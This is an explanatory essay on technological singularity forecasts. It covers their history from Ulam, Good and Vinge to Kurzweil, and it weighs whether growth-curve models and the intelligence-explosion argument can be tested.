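# Singularity forecasts: how they specify mechanism, timescale and agents, and whether they can be tested

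## What a singularity forecast claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technology changes the world so fast that past experience no longer helps anyone predict what comes next. Most people who expect one think machine intelligence will cause it. They expect computers to learn to do the work of the scientists and engineers who build computers, which would speed up progress. A singularity forecast is a claim that such a speed-up will come within some stated or implied period. People have made these forecasts since at least the 1960s, and they disagree about what causes the speed-up, who sets it off, when it will happen, and whether it will take hours or decades.

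### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" came into the subject through Ulam's (1958) obituary of a friend, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, about technology and ways of life changing ever faster. The change seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam described this in a single sentence, gave no date and no cause beyond progress itself, and left it unclear which of the two men chose the word.

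The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause in 1965. In an often-quoted passage, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and argued that it could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, linked the word "singularity" to the creation of something smarter than people. He had used the term before the 1993 essay that many people credit with coining it. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes a passage by Vinge from the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine and a 2001 interview in which he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In the same interview, he said that the creation of something smarter than people was the fundamental reason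 for the singularity, whereas von Neumann had imagined technology too advanced to follow. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, sets out this view at length.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, then popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and other books, arguing from long-run growth curves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, summarizes the 2005 book as claiming that advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology will let people transcend biology by about 2045.

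### Three schools and one word

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, sorted them into three schools in a post for the institute that year. For each school he separated a core claim from a strong claim that goes much further.

He called Kurzweil's school *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have already lived through, which is too little because technology speeds up its own development. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so a forecaster can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

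Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything about that future, because knowing what a superhuman mind will do takes a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could know in advance only if you played at its level.

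Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the third school, the *intelligence explosion*. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reach superintelligence before meeting any physical limit.

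The three core claims are compatible, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099. Under the strong event horizon claim, nobody can make that prediction. The forecaster also assumes that the pace of the human era continues, while under the strong intelligence explosion claim the pace jumps at that point. The strong event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not say so explicitly. Someone who claims that intelligence will climb at transistor speed and reach superintelligence has already predicted a fair amount about what lies beyond the horizon.

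The chess example does not establish the strong event horizon claim, because a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still correctly predict that it will win.

### More meanings, and three shapes of growth

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term in the literature, more than Yudkowsky's three schools cover. Some are close to those three, such as technology that speeds up its own development, with no mention of intelligence, or the emergence of superintelligence, regardless of what follows. Some writers mean a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells combined into animals. Others mean a crisis that comes when a growing, tightly connected system becomes unstable. A few mean the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where progress is fastest and begins to slow. The ninth meaning is progress that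 becomes infinite in finite time, which Sandberg notes hardly anyone thinks plausible. He complains that the word has nonetheless led critics to assume that every singularity involves a mathematical infinity, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

The same evidence can support a singularity forecast under one meaning of the term and contradict it under another. If progress peaked and then slowed down, that would refute a forecast of endless acceleration but confirm a forecast of an inflexion point.

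A singularity forecast also depends on the shape of the growth it assumes. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year. It grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage every year, and so doubles at regular intervals. It grows faster than exponentially if that percentage keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Sandberg shows that even linear growth can produce something like a singularity. In this scenario, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from far below. People are poor at noticing differences between machines that are all much less intelligent than they are. The machines therefore seem to stand still for decades, then cross the narrow human range in a short time and keep improving. Since this would astonish observers even though progress never accelerated, a sudden surprise is weak evidence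 of an intelligence explosion.

### Four things to look for

With so many meanings about, it helps to ask the same four things of every forecast.

One part of a singularity forecast is the *mechanism*, the causal process that is supposed to produce the speed-up. For example, a forecast may propose that AI systems will write better AI software, and readers can ask whether that would work. Pointing out that the curve has always gone up only describes a pattern, without explaining what causes it.

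A forecast also specifies a *timescale*. Sandberg's range runs from the timescale of computers, through hardware development and human life, to history. Two forecasters who both say "fast" may mean speeds that differ by a factor of many thousands.

A forecast also names an *agent*, whoever or whatever brings the change about. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one entity or a small group pulls ahead, from a global one, in which the whole economy advances together. The same mechanism would leave very different people in charge in each case.

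The last element is the *observation that would test the forecast*. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) suggested looking for feedback loops with increasing returns, where a system's growth rises more than proportionately with its size. He also suggested watching progress towards AI or brain emulation (running a copy of a brain as software), because his survey of growth models points to extremely rapid growth once minds become cheap to copy. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither is a test yet, because a test needs a quantity, a level that the quantity should reach, and a date. Without these, an observer could have found some progress towards AI in almost any decade since the 1950s.

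### Timeline and takeoff

A forecast's timescale has two parts, which people often confuse. The *timeline* is the time until a named milestone arrives. The *takeoff* is the passage from a named starting level of AI to a named higher one, and its speed is measured by how long that takes.

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to match human researchers in 2060 and far surpass them by 2061, which is a late arrival and a fast takeoff. Another expects AI to match human researchers in 2030 but take thirty years to far surpass them, which is an early arrival and a slow takeoff. They agree on the date of superintelligence to within about a year, but the first expects that in 2045 no AI will be as good as a human researcher, while the second expects such AI to have existed for fifteen years by then.

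The two claims also need different evidence. If AI matched human researchers in 2030, the first forecaster would be wrong about the timeline by three decades, but his claim that the rest takes one year could still be right.

### Vinge's essay, taken apart

Vinge's 1993 essay is a good example because he took a definite position on most of these points. He named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Programmers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Interfaces might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building pure AI, because the hardest development problems had already been solved in humans. He also suspected that the Internet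 might lead to greater-than-human intelligence first.

Whichever route came first, superhuman minds would then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds in less time. He supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection works, but humans can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us. The analogy makes a large jump conceivable, but it includes no rate of progress and no estimate of how much harder each further improvement might be.

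Vinge based his timeline largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised "if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years. He was less precise about the speed of takeoff, which he expected to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He wondered what the world would look like a month or two later, "or a day or two". In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he described a "hard takeoff" that transforms the world within hours. He thought this was possible partly because malicious software can spread so fast.

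In Vinge's forecast, the agent is nearly everybody rather than a particular laboratory or state. He argued that every advance in automation brings so great a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a government that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Vinge (2010), in notes for a talk, counted hundreds of thousands of researchers on the various paths to the singularity, many of them unaware that they were taking part, and called this breadth one of the strongest arguments for the forecast. It also makes the forecast hard to refute, since failure on one path leaves the others open.

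Finally, the singularity takes its name from the claim that people cannot foresee what comes after it. Vinge wrote of an "opaque wall across the future", a point where people must discard their old models.

| Part of the forecast | What would count against it | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than-human intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | None exists when 2030 ends | Yes, once people agree what qualifies |
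| Hardware keeps improving until then | Performance curves level off early | Yes, years in advance |
| Progress then outruns every earlier technical revolution | Superhuman minds exist and progress keeps its old pace | Only after the first event |
| No government can prevent it | States hold back a feasible technology for decades | Partly: a ban that fails supports it, a short pause settles little |
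| Nobody can foresee what follows | Detailed predictions made beforehand come true | Hardly |

The condition in the first row matters because it can be read loosely or strictly. Vinge remarked in the same essay that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. On a loose reading of his interface route, the event had already happened when he gave the talk. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) sets a far higher bar, requiring creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Two honest judges could look at the same AI system in December 2030 and disagree about whether it met the condition. Vinge also attached no probability to his surprise, so it is unclear how much a miss would count against him.

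Vinge himself did not treat the wall as opaque. Towards the end of his essay, he described minds beyond it that communicate at bandwidths far above speech, and that copy and merge pieces of themselves. He also thought human extinction possible and immortality achievable. These predictions are consistent with a milder claim, that forecasts become much less reliable beyond the wall, but no particular event would confirm or refute that claim.

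Vinge's most useful contribution to testing was a list of symptoms that would suggest whether the Singularity was coming. The symptoms in favour are weak evidence, because ordinary technical progress could also move automation into higher-level jobs and make radical ideas commonplace within months instead of decades. The symptoms against are more specific. If the Singularity was not coming, Vinge expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the design of better chips. One possible reason was that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. A more optimistic minority at a workshop that year had put the gap at no more than a factor of a thousand. By 2010 he judged that hardware was still on track. In the 2007 talk he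 had moved the likely point of failure to software. In that scenario, large projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could disguise it, demand for faster chips would disappear, and Moore's law would end well before chips reached their physical limits.

### What forecasters measure now

The main measured trend in Vinge's 1993 forecast was in hardware, which is an input to AI. Forecasters now also try to measure AI itself, and a few of their measures are common.

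A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with one another and sometimes with humans. *Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, so it is an input, like Vinge's hardware. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need. The evaluation group METR publishes the best-known series of time horizons.

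These scales have different units, and the shape of a trend depends on the unit. The same series of models can improve linearly on an index, gaining a fixed number of points a year, while their time horizon grows exponentially, doubling every few months. A forecaster who says that AI capability will accelerate therefore has to say on which scale.

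## Forecasts read off long-run growth curves

Many singularity forecasts fit a curve to a quantity with a long record, such as world population, economic output or the price of computing, and extend it forward. Some curves, such as hyperbolas, rise to infinity in a particular year, which becomes the forecast date. If the curve has no such year, the forecaster has to pick a level that seems important and work out when the curve will reach it. The agent is civilisation as a whole, since the data combine everyone's activity, and forecasters often leave the cause open.

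### The population equation of 1960

One forecast of this kind named the day. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, predicted that human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They began with the ordinary equation for a growing population:

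dN/dt = aN

Here N is the number of people and a is the yearly birth rate minus the death rate. If a stays constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The population then levels off, as a fruit fly population does in a milk bottle.

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until humanity is in effect one player in a two-player game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play better. So they let a rise with the number of people:

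a = a₀N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation and solving it gives a hyperbola:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

The population becomes infinite at the date t₀. The best fit to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave 2026.87 for t₀, with an error of 5.5 years either way, about 179 billion for K and 0.990 for k. The population estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve.

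Because k is so close to 1, world population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles in about half the time that remains. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would take about 33 years and the one after that about 17, with infinitely many doublings before the end of 2026.

The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the stated error was too large to justify such precision. Von Foerster and his co-authors also playfully extended the curve backwards, which put the population at a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before anyone thinks the universe began.

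More seriously, they calculated that Charlemagne, using the equation and the evidence of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Most of the improvement comes from being closer to the predicted date. As a share of the time remaining, the error falls only from about a quarter for Charlemagne to about a seventh for Napoleon, and it was still about a seventh in 1960.

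### How the fit failed

The forecast date has passed. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), using the United Nations projections of 2024, puts the population on 1 July 2026 at 8.30 billion and its growth that year at 0.83 per cent. The 1960 equation gives about 480 billion for the same day, more than fifty times as many. The curve is therefore already wrong, although its stated error of 5.5 years has not run out.

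When the forecast went wrong depends on the measure used. Sandberg writes that population has not fitted the hyperbola since 1970. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was ahead of schedule at the halfway point in 1994.

The growth rate explains most of the disagreement. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the rate peaked in 1963 at over 2 per cent a year and fell below 1 per cent by 2020. The equation implies only about 1.6 per cent for 1963, so population was then growing faster than forecast. By about 1977 the equation implied 2 per cent and rising, while the real rate had been falling for over a decade. Because of the extra growth in the 1960s, this was not apparent from the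 headcount for years, but anyone watching the growth rate could have seen the forecast failing well before 1993.

Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked back at the equation in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes him as finding that the equation's hyperbolic growth did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating population in the 1960s and 1970s. A good record over about twenty years did not guarantee that the underlying process would continue.

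The link between prosperity and births broke down. The forecast depended on a larger, better organised humanity having a higher *a*, which counts births as well as deaths. But people in many countries chose smaller families. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports from the UN figures that women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. The UN expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024).

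Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, but the paper by von Foerster and colleagues ends by calling for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would cut the birth rate by about half and keep families at just over two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

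Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, accepts that the equation failed, but objects that judging it as a prediction overlooks its tongue-in-cheek purpose. He discussed the paper with von Foerster, and thinks its larger point is that past data cannot be used to predict a system that regulates itself. The paper's subtitle supports him, because it makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before, but other passages do not. Von Foerster and his coauthors concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, and they offered the equation's close fit as evidence for the idea about coalitions. The conditional forecast was never refuted, because the condition did not hold, but the equation was wrong as a theory of how population behaves from the 1960s on.

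### Kremer: more people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a better mechanism for hyperbolic population growth. His *Population Growth and Technological Change* covers one million BC to 1990. He assumed that every person has some chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. A larger population therefore produces more ideas, which improve technology so that it can support more people, who produce still more ideas.

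Sandberg sets out the model. Output depends on technology A and population L, with diminishing returns because land is limited. Income per person stays at subsistence, because any surplus goes into raising more children. Technology improves at a rate proportional to population:

dA/dt = BLA

If income per person cannot rise, better technology can only show up as more people, so the growth rate of population is proportional to the growth rate of technology. That in turn is proportional to population. Hence:

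dL/dt = cL²

The constant c combines B with the strength of the diminishing returns. The solution is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1; the 1960 paper's estimate was 0.990, with an error of 0.009. The two methods produce nearly the same curve, which is some support for it, though both use much the same population history.

Kremer checked the prediction and found that population growth had been roughly proportional to population for most of history. He also compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from one another when the ice sheets melted about twelve thousand years ago. If people are the source of ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 the Old World was the most advanced and Tasmania the least. This is better evidence than the curve because it compares separate places at the same date, while a trend over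 time can have many causes. But there were only four places, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

The loop in the model depends on higher income leading to population growth. It can break when richer parents have fewer children, because technology still improves but no longer increases the number of inventors at the old rate.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modeled estimates of world output over the last two million years as a series of exponential growth modes. Sandberg reports that three modes, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry, fit the estimates well, and better than a single hyperbolic curve did. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry.

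The last figure, a doubling time of 6.3 years, describes the industrial mode on its own. It implies growth of over 11 per cent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. In Hanson's fit, industry complements farming instead of simply replacing it, so the older mode holds back total growth and the transition is gradual.

A guess at the next growth mode assumes that the jump in growth rate will resemble the earlier ones. The economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by those ratios gives a world economy that doubles every nine to sixteen days. Hanson also noticed that each mode lasted a similar number of doublings, which would put the next transition sometime in the 21st century. Past transitions took less time than one doubling of the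 old mode, so this one might take only a few years.

Two jumps are weak evidence for a third, and nothing in the fit explains why one should happen or why it should be the same size. However, unlike the hyperbolas, Hanson's pattern has steady growth within each mode, so decades without acceleration do not count against it. That makes the forecast more consistent with the last sixty years, but also harder to refute before the century ends.

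### Roodman's range of futures

David Roodman, then a researcher at the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, returned to the hyperbola in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitting it to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added randomness, so that growth follows the equation on average but wars, plagues and inventions can raise or lower it, with effects that carry forward. The model therefore produces many possible futures, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

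Randomness also lets the forecaster check the model against history by fitting it to the data up to some date and asking how unusual the next observation was. Roodman found that growth was faster in the industrial era, and slower in recent decades, than the earlier data suggested. If the equation underestimates growth in one period and overestimates it in the next, the shocks modeled as random may not be random, in which case the range of forecast dates is too narrow.

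Roodman thought the result showed that the world economy is less stable over the very long run than a century of steady growth suggests, but he did not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources to the model, it could collapse as well as explode. The median explosion date of 2047 is hard to test because half of the simulated explosions come later, so reaching the end of 2048 without one would count only mildly against the model.

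### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecast on more than population or output. He claims that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because it uses the methods from one stage to create the next. As a process becomes more effective, people also put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows. Individual technologies reach their limits, but others replace them and the overall curve continues. For instance, when engineers can no longer shrink one kind of component, they switch to a different kind.

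Sandberg gives the mathematics. If the pace of technology is proportional to the world's knowledge W, and knowledge grows in proportion to that pace, then dW/dt is proportional to W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil adds computing resources that grow exponentially by themselves and multiply the pace of discovery. Growth then becomes double exponential, meaning that the growth rate also rises exponentially. Knowledge grows extremely fast but stays finite at every date.

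Sandberg asks why computing resources should grow independently of knowledge. If knowledge made the economy richer, and a richer economy bought more computers, then the resources would also depend on W and the equation would reach infinity in finite time. Kurzweil resisted this in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He said it was hard to justify knowledge growing in proportion to a power of itself greater than 1, and he thought infinite information too unlikely to accept. A Kurzweil curve and a Roodman curve therefore differ because of a modelling choice about one feedback.

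Kurzweil's equation has no special year, so he gets his dates by comparing the falling price of computation with estimates of what the human brain can do. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. He set the singularity at 2045, by which time he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both dates and said that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and greatly multiplied their own intelligence.

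The 2029 date is easier to test than the 2045 date, although judges can disagree about how hard a Turing test should be. The 2045 date depends on a threshold that Kurzweil chose. If he had chosen a million instead of a billion, the same curve would put the singularity years earlier. The curve tracks the price of computation, which is only an input, so however regular the trend has been, it is not evidence that cheap hardware will lead to human-level intelligence.

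### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil also supported his law with a chart of turning points, from the origin of life to the computer, in which the gaps shrink over time. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had collected such a list from many sources. He assumed that a turning point adds more complexity the sooner the next one follows. He found that a logistic, or S-shaped, curve fit best, with the present about halfway up, so change should now start to slow down. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of such shifts was doubling every decade. Modis replied by attacking Kurzweil's method and disputing that the data were independent.

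Independence matters because people who compile such lists read one another. If fifteen lists all include the printing press as a turning point, their compilers may be repeating a convention. Recent events also look bigger and are easier to recall, which alone would make the gaps between events seem to shrink towards the present. The forecaster can choose both the events and the curve with a hoped-for result in mind.

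Sandberg's survey contains several more attempts, which show how much freedom this leaves. Gerald Hawkins, an astronomer, derived a formula for "mindsteps", fundamental shifts in human thinking, from five data points. Laurent Nottale and colleagues used the economic crises of Western civilisation. David LePoire used the history of physics and found that its midpoint had already passed. Sergey Kapitza kept the population hyperbola but allowed for limits on human reproduction, which removes the infinity.

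| Forecaster | Series | Curve | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population | Hyperbola | Infinite in late 2026 |
| Kapitza | World population | Hyperbola with a limit on reproduction | Growth begins to slow in 2000 |
| Hawkins | Five "mindsteps" | Intervals that shrink by a fixed factor | Steps pile up at 2053 |
| Nottale and colleagues | Economic crises | Accelerating cycles | About 2080 |
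| LePoire | Progress in physics | S-curve | Midpoint in 1925 |
| Modis | Evolutionary turning points | S-curve | Midpoint about now |
| Hanson | World output | Successive exponentials | Next jump this century |
| Roodman | World output | Hyperbola with random shocks | Median 2047 |
| Kurzweil | Price of computation | Double exponential | 2045 |

Measured quantities such as population leave less room for choice than lists of events. But the three forecasters who avoided lists of events and still expect an explosion or a jump this century disagree about the shape of the curve. Sandberg adds that population does not track technology directly and has biological limits. The rough agreement between Roodman, Kurzweil and Hawkins on the middle of the century is weak confirmation, since they are not dating the same event.

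### S-curves and old data

An S-curve can look exactly like an exponential at first. Logistic growth follows the equation

dX/dt = rX(C − X)

where C is a ceiling. While X is far below the ceiling, the bracket hardly changes and growth is practically exponential. When X has reached 1 per cent of the ceiling, its growth rate has dropped by only 1 per cent, and errors in historical estimates would easily hide a difference that small. The data from the early part of the curve therefore say very little about how high the ceiling is or when growth will slow.

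The best reply, from Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that a hyperbola can describe a long stretch of growth well even if growth never becomes infinite, so long as it fits better than equally simple curves and explains why growth is so fast. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, growth might follow the hyperbola over an enormous range before levelling off. Sandberg similarly compares the hyperbola's infinity to those in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying.

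If something unknown must take over before the curve becomes vertical, the models can still be valid, but the date at which the curve would reach infinity is only an upper limit on how long they can hold. Population followed its hyperbola fairly well up to about 5.5 billion, and nothing in the curve indicated that it would diverge at that point.

The early data are also weak, because nobody recorded world output in antiquity, let alone two million years ago. Researchers estimate it largely by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per head, usually set near subsistence. The resulting output series inherits the shape of the population series, so finding a hyperbola in both is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Von Foerster and colleagues tried to remove population estimates that were merely copied from one another, but that doesn't correct errors in the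 originals.

The choice of starting point also matters. Nautilus reports Birchenall's example of an observer in 200 BC who extends the population trend since the Neolithic, when farming began, and so expects today's population by the year 1000. A hyperbola that fits one period can therefore be badly wrong for the next, even long before modern birth control. This is less of a problem for Hanson's steps, because he would expect a change of mode, but his earliest doubling time is based on the weakest data.

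### The slowdown since the 1960s

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, uses Kremer's account to explain why growth stopped accelerating after thousands of years. On this account, growth accelerated because wealth supported more people, who had more ideas, which created more wealth. This loop broke when population growth slowed. Machinery made up for some of the loss after the Industrial Revolution, but not enough, so falling birth rates prevented a singularity that would otherwise have come. Alexander adds that AI might restore the loop, because money could then buy more researchers without population growth.

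Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist, sees less of a discontinuity. In Sandberg's summary, he compares the change to a shift in biological strategy, from having many offspring and giving each little care to having few and giving each a lot. Parents who have fewer children educate them longer, and each child may contribute more to technology. Population growth would slow while technology kept accelerating.

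Heylighen's version can be tested without waiting for a singularity. If better-educated inventors have made up for the missing ones, growth in output per person should have kept rising after the 1960s. Roodman's comparison is evidence against this, because world output in recent decades has grown more slowly than his equation predicted. The slowdown does not refute Alexander's version, but that version is no longer a forecast read off a curve. The past trend comes from a period when people were the source of ideas, so two thousand years of population data cannot show whether AI systems can take their place. Sandberg similarly thinks this kind of data can probably neither support nor refute claims about intelligence explosions in general.

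### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, proposed examining the present economy instead of extrapolating from past growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021; working paper 2015), he asked what the statistics should show if information technology were about to make growth explode.

Computing is getting cheaper very fast, while most other things are not. His argument depends on how easily firms and consumers can replace those other things with computing. If substitution is easy, they will buy more and more computing, its share of the economy will approach 100%, and the economy will eventually grow as fast as computing does. If substitution is hard, computing's share of spending will shrink, and things that do not get much cheaper, such as haircuts, will limit overall growth.

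On the demand side, Nordhaus checked whether the products with the fastest falling prices were taking a growing share of spending. They were not, which suggests that consumers cannot substitute easily enough to bring on a singularity. On the production side, an approaching singularity should make productivity growth accelerate, and he found no sign of this. It should also raise the share of income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, and that share had risen. So had information technology's share of the capital stock. But most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

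The two positive results could have other causes. Capital's share can rise because of weaker unions, monopoly profits or expensive housing, none of which has much to do with computers replacing labour. The negative results come from an economy that did not yet have AI that could readily replace workers. If AI systems only became good substitutes for workers above some level of ability, the tests would stay negative until shortly before their results mattered. Nordhaus's data also end before the AI investment of the 2020s. Still, each test uses a quantity in the national accounts and a predicted direction of change, so anyone can repeat it when new figures come out.

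## The argument that machines will design better machines

Fitting a curve to the past leaves open whether machines could take over from people as the source of new ideas. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, thought that they could, and that progress would then run away. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the case in a few sentences, which break down into four steps:

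1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first step is a definition, so the only possible dispute is whether anyone can build such a machine. Good expected people to do it with artificial neural networks that learn from reinforcement, much as a child does. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if people could build a machine that intelligent, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent.

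The third step follows from the first two, though Good left the reasoning implicit. Chalmers (2010) spells it out in *The Singularity*. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design a machine better than any that humans can design, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

The fourth step does not follow unless each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to obtain, a premise Good never stated. Without it, every machine could be better than its designer, but by a smaller margin each time.

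### Two chains of machines

Suppose we can measure intelligence, and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100. In a steady chain, each machine designs a successor that scores 10 per cent higher. In a halving chain, the first gain is also 10 per cent, but the next is 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

| Generations of successors | Steady chain | Halving chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
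| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 121.4 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

The steady chain grows without limit, while the halving chain never gets past about 121.4. Both fit Good's third step, because every machine in them is better than the one that designed it. Both also leave human intelligence far behind, since Good defined the first machine as already far ahead of us. His description therefore covers both unlimited growth and growth that has practically stopped after five generations.

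Intelligence can grow without limit even if each generation gains less than the last. This happens if the first gain is 10 per cent and later gains are a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, but intelligence then takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to grow tenfold. Unlimited growth therefore does not require Good's missing premise, but growth fast enough to be called an explosion needs gains that shrink much more slowly than these.

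In the late 1940s, John von Neumann thought that machines that build other machines have a critical size, below which each one produces something simpler than itself. Above that size the process could "become explosive", but only "if properly arranged" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). He never defined his measure of complexity precisely, so nobody can use it to check which side of the threshold a given machine is on. Zhang and colleagues add that most of the gains from self-improvement in today's language models taper off quickly, as in the halving chain. Those experiments mostly change a model's prompts, tools or surrounding code, so they are weaker evidence about a system that designs and trains a successor from scratch.

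### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, made the argument more careful. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises, each of which allows for certain exceptions:

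1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, it will soon lead to AI++.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to produce it faster. Either argument could fail if the brain works in ways no machine can reproduce, but he thinks there is little evidence for that.

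The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if someone can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. An opponent would have to say that humans are at or near a limit, either on intelligence itself or on our ability to create it, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped there.

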